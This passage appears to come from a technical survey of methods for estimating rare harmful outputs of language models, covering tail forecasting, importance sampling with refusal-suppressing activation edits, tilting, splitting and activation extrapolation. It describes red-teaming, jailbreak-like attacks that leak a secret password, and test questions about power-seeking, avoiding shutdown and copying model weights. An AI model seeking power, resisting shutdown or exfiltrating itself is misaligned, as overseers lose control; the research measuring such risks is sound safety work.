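Another experiment used less adversarial prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers combined them with 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere, and measured the probability of the misaligned choice. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline on questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, which are the questions where a forecast is needed. When the researchers averaged over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice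 questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

The last experiment tested automated red-teaming, in which one model writes prompts to make another fail. A red-teamer with a fixed budget could generate many prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer, better ones with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasts from small samples identified the better option in 63 per cent of 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

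None of these deployments was more than three orders of magnitude larger than its test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, though Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation. They note that their method gives no uncertainty estimates and doesn't check whether the test set reaches the tail. Angell and colleagues apply the same theory to unseen queries, using risk estimates from the sampling method described in the next section.

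### How the forecast depends on the shape of the tail

The table compares five assumptions about the tail in the running example. All five curves pass through the same two points, 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 per cent of prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1 per cent. Each entry gives the lowest p(x) in a rarer group of prompts.

| Assumed tail | Top 0.01% | Top 0.001% | Top 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log p against log n | 1% | 100% | impossible |
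| Fréchet family for the scores, shape 0.2 | 0.8% | 17% | 71% |
| Gumbel-tail line | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Normal distribution of scores | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Reversed Weibull family for the scores, shape −0.2 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the Fréchet row, each tenfold increase in n adds 1.6 times as much to the score as the previous one. In the reversed Weibull row, each increase adds 0.63 times as much as the previous one, and no prompt can have a p(x) above 1 per cent.

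The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 prompts lie roughly between the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent, where the curves agree. Only a slight bend in these ten noisy points could distinguish the curves, yet their predictions for the top 0.001 per cent range from 0.2 to 100 per cent.

The normal row also shows a gap in the argument for fitting a line. Jones and colleagues argue that the log of S is linear in the tail for any score whose maximum approaches the Gumbel family. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the normal distribution belongs to that family, but the log of its S falls roughly as −ψ²/2. This curve looks straight over a short range but gets steeper as n grows. A line fitted to the ten highest scores would therefore overestimate the risk, and the error would grow with n.

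Forecasts of behaviour frequency are much more sensitive to small differences in the tail. At the top 0.001 per cent, the Gumbel-tail and normal forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3, but their estimates of the share of prompts with p(x) above 0.5 differ by a factor of about 500,000 (4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁶). Jones and colleagues attribute the baseline's large errors on behaviour frequency to this sensitivity.

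### Errors when the tail is exactly straight

Jones and colleagues noticed that their red-teaming forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations. Schwarzer and Niekum trace such a bias to the fitting procedure. The ten scores are random, while their plotted positions, log(i/m), are fixed, but least squares on log S wrongly treats the scores as exact and the positions as noisy. The fitted line is therefore too flat when log S is plotted against the score, so the forecast score rises too quickly with n. The choice of positions adds to the bias.

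They calculate that, for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the average forecast on a straight tail equals the expected top score of a deployment 2.7 times as large. Their formula gives a factor of nearly five for 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 deployed ones. This bias makes the forecasts too high, which is the more cautious direction, and they derive corrections that remove it exactly.

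Chance causes a larger error than bias. In the example with 44 and 891 prompts, the typical (root-mean-square) error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. Bias accounts for a tenth of the mean squared error, and chance variation in the deployment's top score accounts for another 15 per cent. Most of the rest comes from fitting a line to ten random scores. The original experiments support this, because averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts over many random test sets, which a developer with one small test set cannot do, cut the log error from 0.80 to 0.38.

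Using more than ten scores would reduce the noise but add prompts from outside the tail, where the line may not fit.

### Groups of prompts missing from the test

All these calculations assume that the highest scores in the test come from the same part of the distribution as the highest scores in deployment. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a separate group, such as a particular jailbreak, and fails half the time. If the group's share of prompts is ε, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it and a deployment of n prompts includes it is

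(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

For m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, this is 90 per cent. The ten highest test scores then include none from the group. The line still forecasts a worst-query risk of 1.7 per cent, when the true figure is at least 50 per cent, and an aggregate risk of 12 per cent, when the true figure is more than 99 per cent. Fitting another tail family would not help, because it would use the same ten scores. By the 3/N rule, a test of 1,000 prompts with no member of such a group shows only that the group probably makes up less than 0.3 per cent of prompts.

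This problem may be more common than it appears in the data from Jones and colleagues. For each question in the main experiment, one model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions, so they are probably more alike than real users' messages. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the power law may reflect how harmfulness varies between the prompts in a dataset more than it reflects the model's outputs.

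Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with a word from a blocklist. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The fitting bias pushes forecasts upwards, so some feature of these tails must have outweighed it. A missing group or a tail heavier than exponential would have this effect.

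They also examined four scores on WildChat conversations, including reply length and toxicity. The tails of all four distributions became thinner than exponential near their upper ends, where a small test would not reach. The direction of the forecast error can therefore depend on how far the forecaster extrapolates. It can also change if the test and deployment prompts come from different distributions, which a later section covers.

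### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. They split a set of prompts at random into a small test and a large deployment, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a secret password in its system prompt. About 0.3 per cent of the user prompts were optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training the model reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while correcting the forecasts afterwards, without changing the model, reduced it by a factor of less than six.

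A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the experiment with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method avoids this by blocking the parts of each update that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

On WildChat, early training runs made the models' replies collapse. A gentler version kept the replies normal, improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and reduced the overall squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful to developers who need repeated forecasts from small tests. Training also doesn't protect against a kind of prompt that is missing from both the small test and the training sets.

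## Estimating a rare probability by sampling from a shifted distribution

Forecasts of the worst prompts start from an estimate of p(x) for each prompt in the test. If p(x) is 10⁻⁶, estimating it by counting failures takes millions of outputs per prompt. Testers need fewer outputs if they sample from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correct the estimate for the difference between the two distributions.

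### Importance sampling

Let Q be the proposal distribution, the substitute from which the tester samples. Multiplying and dividing each term of p(x) by Q gives

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · B(y) = Σ Q(y | x) · [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] · B(y)

The last sum is an average over outputs drawn from Q. The tester draws k outputs from Q, gives each failure y the weight P(y | x) / Q(y | x) and each harmless output the weight zero, and divides the sum of the weights by k. On average this estimate equals p(x), as long as Q gives a positive probability to every failure that P can produce.

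Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt with probability 10⁻⁴, and an altered version gives each harmful reply a thousand times as often. Of 1,000 replies from the altered version, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴, with a standard error of 9.5 per cent of that value. Direct sampling would need 1.1 million replies to be as precise.

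The best possible proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight would then equal p(x), and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so researchers try to approximate it.

Real weights vary because the weight of a reply is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 tokens, 1,000 weighted samples then contain less information than one unweighted sample. If the two models differ only on the first 20 tokens, 1,000 weighted samples contain about as much information as 450 unweighted ones.

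### When the proposal misses a failure

In the next example, the total probability of a harmful reply is again 10⁻⁴, but the model can fail in two ways. The proposal is a version of the model that rarely refuses, so it hardly ever produces a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies.

| Kind of harmful reply | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples |
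|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Refuses, then complies | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 90 | 0.001 |

In 99.9 per cent of tests, the sample contains only replies that comply at once. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of 10 per cent of the estimate. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, one reply that does not comply at once, with a weight of 90, raises the estimate to 9 per cent, which is 900 times too high. The average over all tests is still exactly the true value, 10⁻⁴. If the proposal could never produce such a reply, for example because a truncation rule discarded its opening token, the estimate would stay at 10⁻⁵ however many samples the tester drew.

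A common check is whether the weights of all samples, harmful or not, average about 1. It would not reveal the problem, because the missing replies lower that average by only 0.00009.

One safeguard is to draw half the replies from the original model and treat the whole sample as coming from an equal mixture of the original and shifted distributions. No weight can then exceed 2, and the method never needs more than about twice as many samples as direct sampling. A test of 1,000 samples would still usually contain none of the second kind of reply, which would appear about once in 22,000 samples.

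### Proposals made by altering activations

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five models and 313 harmful queries from their repeated-sampling experiment. They made each proposal distribution by altering a model's activations so that the model refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more variable.

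They limited this variation in two ways. At each token they could mix the original model's probabilities into the proposal, and after a set number of tokens they could let the original model generate the rest of the reply. Mixing at every token ensures that the proposal can produce any reply the original model can, but it limits the probability ratio only for each token, not for the whole reply. With equal shares, a reply's weight can still reach 2²⁰, or about a million, after 20 tokens. They chose the settings that brought the proposal closest to the ideal one on a tenth of the queries, then used one proposal per model for all queries. For all five models, this choice gave smaller errors than the other alteration strengths they tried.

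Importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also used two of the models to estimate rates of sycophancy and invented facts, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

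The comparison is a weak check on the lowest probabilities. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average. Even ten failures give a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (The paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.) The comparison also leaves out every query with no failure among the direct samples, which excludes 82 per cent of queries for Olmo-3-7B. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², at which direct sampling would need 200 billion replies to produce one failure on average. Nobody can therefore tell whether that estimate is right or whether the proposal missed a more common kind of failure.

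The method needs a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. Importance sampling does not reduce the judge's false positives. In the first example, a harmless reply has an importance weight of about 1, so one false positive counts as much as a thousand real failures.

### Rewording a query and forecasting new ones

Because the estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could compare many wordings of the same request. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each query in 25 ordinary ways, without attempting a jailbreak. Grok-3 declined to reword four queries, which left 309. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimates were as follows.

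| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The last column gives the highest of 25 estimates, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording and could partly reflect noise. Direct sampling, with 100 samples for each of 100 queries, confirmed that much of the effect is real. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of queries with at least one harmful reply rose from 11 per cent with the original wording to 61 per cent with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from 5 to 31 per cent. A measurement of p(x) for one wording is therefore a poor guide to p(x) for other wordings of the same request.

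The researchers then used the estimates to forecast the risk from other queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a p(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They estimated F from a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings, and the forecasts closely matched the other 70 per cent.

This was an easy test. The method uses the measured shares directly, without fitting a tail, so it can't forecast a p(x) above the highest one in the evaluation set. The larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. The rewordings were split at random, so almost every request in the larger set also had a rewording in the smaller one. The result shows that the method can forecast for new wordings of known requests, which is much easier than forecasting for new requests.

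### Tilting the distribution towards a score

Exponential tilting constructs a proposal from a score φ(y) instead of an altered model. It multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with the score:

Pₜ(y) = P(y) · exp(t · φ(y)) / Z(t)

Here t sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 6 and each score is ten times rarer than the one below it, so a score of 6 has a probability of about one in a million. If the tilt multiplies each score's probability by 10 for every point, all seven scores become about equally common.

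The software can't sample from Pₜ token by token, because the score depends on the finished text. Dorman and colleagues therefore used transition path sampling, a technique from computational chemistry. It starts with a complete text and repeats three steps.

1. Cut the text at a random point.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new text with probability min(1, exp(t · [φ(new) − φ(old)])), and otherwise keep the old one.

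A text with a higher score always replaces the old one, and a text with a lower score sometimes does. After enough steps, the texts follow Pₜ. The original model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the tester needs neither the weights nor the token probabilities. But the tester must be able to make the model continue a partly written reply.

Dorman and colleagues studied 100-token continuations of a story opening about a rhinoceros, written by a TinyStories model with about 8 million parameters. They used two scores, the readability index and the log-probability of the continuation. For each score they ran ten tilts in each direction, increasing the strength gradually, which produced about 8 million texts. They added 200,000 texts from the untilted model and treated the collection as one sample from a mixture. The weights depend on the unknown values of Z(t), so they solved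 for all of those values at once. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores, since otherwise nothing in the data links their values of Z(t).

For comparison, the researchers also drew 4.2 million direct samples, using the same number of generated tokens. That many direct samples can hardly measure a probability below one in 4.2 million (about 2 × 10⁻⁷). The tilted samples gave estimates several orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower confidence intervals in the tails. Doubling the number of steps still changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, so the researchers treat those only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

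Many of the texts with the highest readability index repeated a syllable dozens of times to form one enormous word, although a very high index should indicate difficult prose. The index adds 4.71 points for each extra letter in the average word, so a single 100-letter word in a 30-word text adds about 15 points. The model also gave these texts a high probability, although nothing like them appears in its training data. The estimates correctly describe how often the index is high, but that is a poor measure of how often the story is difficult to read.

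The method depends on good mixing, meaning that the sequence of texts covers all the relevant possibilities in the time available. Under strong tilts, sequences often got stuck in repetitive texts. Cutting a text near the beginning discards whatever made its score high, so the rule nearly always rejects the new version and the opening hardly changes. Dorman and colleagues capped the readability index at 15 to reduce the problem, ran parallel sequences, and discarded the results for any tilt on which the sequences disagreed. But sequences that all miss the same kind of text would still agree. With another opening, one tail of the tilted estimate did not extend as far as the estimate from direct sampling.

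The score must also vary among outputs that are not failures. If it is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, the tilt cannot steer sampling toward failures until the model happens to produce one, which at a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about a million attempts. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a related score, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe text. Cost also limits the method, since their main results took about a billion tokens for one prompt, or 1,000 dollars at the price assumed earlier.

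### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

A tester can also approach a rare event in stages. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Six stages with a conditional probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of one in a million. With 1,000 samples per stage, of which 100 carry over to the next, the tester needs 5,500 evaluations. The standard error is 23 per cent of the overall probability if the samples within each stage are independent, and larger if they are not. Direct sampling would need about 18 million evaluations for the same precision.

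*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts with a method called RareTrap. It looks for two behaviours that waste computation: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that endlessly repeat themselves. The open-weight models used greedy decoding, so each prompt either produced the behaviour or did not, and the estimated probability is the share of prompts that did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default sampling, so their estimates also reflect randomness in the output.

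The method needs a prompt distribution D that it can explore in small steps. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed map turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a "surrogate" model, where each token has its own position. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt, and the resulting 40 tokens need not form a sentence.

The first stage draws 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. The next stage makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and rejects any change that makes the reply shorter than the shortest of those 100. For Qwen3-14B, this threshold was 330 tokens after the first stage and 562 after the second. In the third set of prompts, about 39 per cent of replies reached 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.39 per cent. The table shows the results for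 all 12 models with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, except in the last column, where the surrogate is the tested model itself unless marked.

| Model | Replies of 20,000 tokens or more, Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate | Different surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
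| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | not tested |

Changing the surrogate changed the result for Nemotron-Nano-9B by a factor of nearly 60, because it changed D. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn readers to treat the figures as reference measures and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A shared surrogate allows a comparison between models, but only on strings of this kind. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reflects the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit, hidden reasoning had almost always used all the tokens, so the user would have received no visible text.

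Most of these probabilities are high enough to measure directly. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the first 200 prompts were enough and the method did no splitting. The researchers compared the method's estimates with direct sampling in four cases. In each case, the average estimate over five runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

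Splitting needs a graded score that rises as prompts get closer to the event. Reply length worked here, but a judge's score would not if it were the same for every refusal. If endless replies came from prompts whose neighbours produce very short replies, the early stages would select other prompts and could miss the endless replies. Each new prompt is a small change to an old one, so the samples may also mix poorly and stay too close to the prompts they started from. If many prompts tie at a threshold and 15 per cent reach it, the method still multiplies by 0.1, although the correct factor for that stage is 0.15.

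### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Pernice and Aranguri claim that their method, which doesn't reweight its samples, is up to 30 times more efficient. They start from Qwen 3 4B and a version altered to stop refusing, and average the two models' scores for each token before the softmax. Gradually shifting the average from the altered version to the original gives a series of intermediate models. Once the compliance rate is below 50 per cent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line along this series. They measure the rate where compliance is still common and extend the line to estimate the original model's rate.

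Their test used HarmBench requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish the requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that would not. The score was the chance that a request from the first group received a higher estimate than one from the second. This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too low. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests and can't be compared with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues found for estimating the probabilities themselves.

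The method also outperformed importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton had found to work best for single-token outputs. But the importance sampling in this comparison drew every reply from the fully altered model, without the mixing, handover and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

The estimate is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the measured points. Suppose the compliance rate is 10 per cent when the original model makes up 60 per cent of the average, and 1 per cent when it makes up 70 per cent. Extending the line gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ for the original model. If the slope halved after the last measurement, the true rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 30 times higher. Taking more samples at the measured points would not reveal this error. Importance sampling, by contrast, converges on the true rate as long as the proposal covers every failure. Pernice and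 Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

### Learning a proposal during training

Developers can also use a proposal to make failures rarer. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so the training signal against bad outputs disappears as they become rare. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model, as the proposal, to produce outputs that the first model could plausibly write but that receive a low reward. The second model's target distribution is an exponentially tilted version of the first model's distribution. They then lower the first model's probability of those outputs, alongside the usual training.

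The second model must find as many kinds of failure as possible, so the researchers train it with a measure of error that heavily penalises missing any part of the target. On some other measures, a model could score well by repeating a single kind of bad output.

In a toy experiment, a small model completed a single prompt using at most two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. Standard training soon stopped reducing this probability, while the new method reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. With two larger models, of 135 million and about a billion parameters, the new method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad outputs, even though it made half as many updates to the main model. It also seemed to make an automated attack less successful, though this test used only ten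 prompts.

The experiments used small models and short outputs. Zhao and colleagues expect learning to be harder for the second model when the first rarely fails, as with the models that developers release. The experiments also used the same reward model to guide training and to define a bad output, so some of the improvement may come from outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

The second model may be a poor proposal for measuring how often the trained model still fails, because training has already suppressed the failures that the second model finds. Most of the remaining failures may be ones it misses. Importance sampling could then give a low estimate with a small standard error, as in the example of the model that refuses before it complies.

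## Estimating a rare probability from activations without finding a failure

Importance sampling and splitting give an estimate above zero only if at least one failure turns up among the samples. Finding one can be as hard as finding a jailbreak, and for some models it is practically impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, for that code's probability.

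Wu and Hilton propose an alternative, which they call activation extrapolation. The tester runs the model on ordinary prompts, records its internal activations or token scores, and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the share of the fitted distribution that lies in the region where the model would fail. The model doesn't have to fail on any of the prompts, but the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted distribution in a region where the tester may have no data.

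### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested the idea on three small Transformers with one, two and four layers. The behaviour they studied was the model producing a particular target token as its next token. They used greedy decoding, so r is the share of prompts that produce the target. They drew prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, and sampled each token independently.

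To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per target, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

### Two ways to extrapolate

Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler method. For each prompt, the tester records the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token, and treats these gaps as draws from a normal distribution. The target token has the highest score only when the gap is zero. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of reaching it is about 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton replaced the exact normal tail with a similar formula whose four constants they fitted to the known rates.

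Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the 512 activations from which the model computes its token scores in the last step.

1. Record these activations for n prompts and whiten them, which means changing the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. Find the region where the target token has the highest score, and the point in it that is nearest to the average activation. The line from the average to this point gives a direction.
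3. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that fall in the region.

The 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register a rate of 10⁻⁹. For each b, the values of a that lead into the region form a single interval, so the software only needs to count the recorded values in that interval, without building every combination.

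The number of prompts needed depends on how much each part contributes to the failure. If a and b contribute equally, about 1/√r prompts are enough, or 32,000 for a failure rate r of 10⁻⁹. If only a matters, recombining the parts doesn't help, and the tester needs about a billion prompts.

### The presumption of independence

Combining parts from different prompts is valid only if a and b are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton rely on a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. The idea comes from earlier work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu.

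The presumption can be badly wrong. Suppose each part is usually near zero but equals +1 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1 for another one in 10,000. The model fails only when both parts equal +1. The table shows three ways the parts could be related, all with zero correlation.

| Relation between the parts | Estimate from recombining | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| When one is extreme, the other is too in 10% of cases, with either sign equally likely | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
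| Never extreme on the same prompt | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

In the second case, the estimate is 500 times too low, and a test of 65,536 prompts would still produce no failures 72 per cent of the time. This pattern could arise if unusual prompts made many activations large at once.

Wu and Hilton found signs of this problem. When they gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition far more prompts than the budget allowed, its error fell and then levelled off above importance sampling's error. More prompts reduce random error but can't correct a false assumption, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption of independence.

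### Scoring an estimate of a rare probability

Squared error is a poor score for rare events. If the true rate is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², although it is 1,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate r to the estimate g:

r/g − ln(r/g) − 1

The loss is zero when g = r. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

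Wu and Hilton compared the two extrapolation methods with two forms of importance sampling over prompts. One adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it can exploit interactions between tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
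| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size, and Gaussian Logit Difference did only slightly better than a constant estimate. Importance sampling was still not very accurate on the four-layer model, where its loss was 1.48. A single estimate would have that loss if it were about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

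The comparison favoured importance sampling in two ways. First, importance sampling needs new model runs for every target, whereas Quadratic Logit Decomposition can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256. Second, importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing each method's estimate g with a · gᶜ + b, where the constants were fitted to the true rates of the other targets. A tester of a new behaviour would have no true rates to fit them to.

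### A new score and a new method

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark without that correction. Their score is

r^(α−2) · ∫ (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from r to g

The exponent α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimating a rate than overestimating it, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, the loss penalizes errors in the two directions almost equally. The table applies both versions to a true rate of 10⁻⁷, using the paper's ε for α = 1.5.

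| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Loss with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 59 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 58 |
| Zero | infinite | about 330 |

The new estimation method applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It first whitens recorded activations and fits them with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. In each round, it keeps the 40 per cent of 2,000 activation vectors closest to producing the target token and randomly moves copies of them according to the fitted distribution. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds. The method must reach activations that produce the target, but it does not need a prompt that leads to them.

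These are the average losses with α = 1.5:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The methods rank in nearly the reverse of their 2024 order. Much of the change probably comes from the very large penalty now given to zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved the method's results.

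The ranking of the two activation methods depends on α. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the rarest rates, which adds little to its loss when α = 2. At that setting, its average loss was 5 to 85 times lower than the new method's. A developer who worries most about missing a danger might therefore prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition, even though it is less accurate under the symmetric score.

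None of these methods is accurate enough to rely on without correction. Answering 10⁻⁷ for every target would score about 5 by the same formula with α = 1.5, which is better than every entry in the table. A tester would not normally know that all the true rates lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as that answer requires, but the comparison shows how far off many of the raw estimates were.

The new method also depends heavily on the assumed tail. For 12 targets on the two-layer model with hexadecimal prompts, Parulekar and Liu found that 92 per cent of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, 8 per cent with the Student-t distribution that they used elsewhere, and none with a still heavier tail. On two other prompt distributions, the choice made little difference. The standard version treats the whitened coordinates as independent, which is a form of the assumption that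 weakens Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It may also reach some activations that do not correspond to any possible prompt.

A rate of 10⁻⁹ produces only about four hits in 2³² prompts, so the benchmark's "true" value has a standard error of about 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, their method no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size with α = 1.5. Their method had its largest advantage on the rarest targets, but took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

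### Training a model to lower the estimate

A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure, using gradient descent if the estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which means finding prompts that cause failures and training on them. An activation-based estimate can be above zero even when nobody has found such a prompt, so lowering it might suppress failures that a search would miss. For this reason, Wu and Hilton argue that minimising an estimated probability generalises adversarial training.

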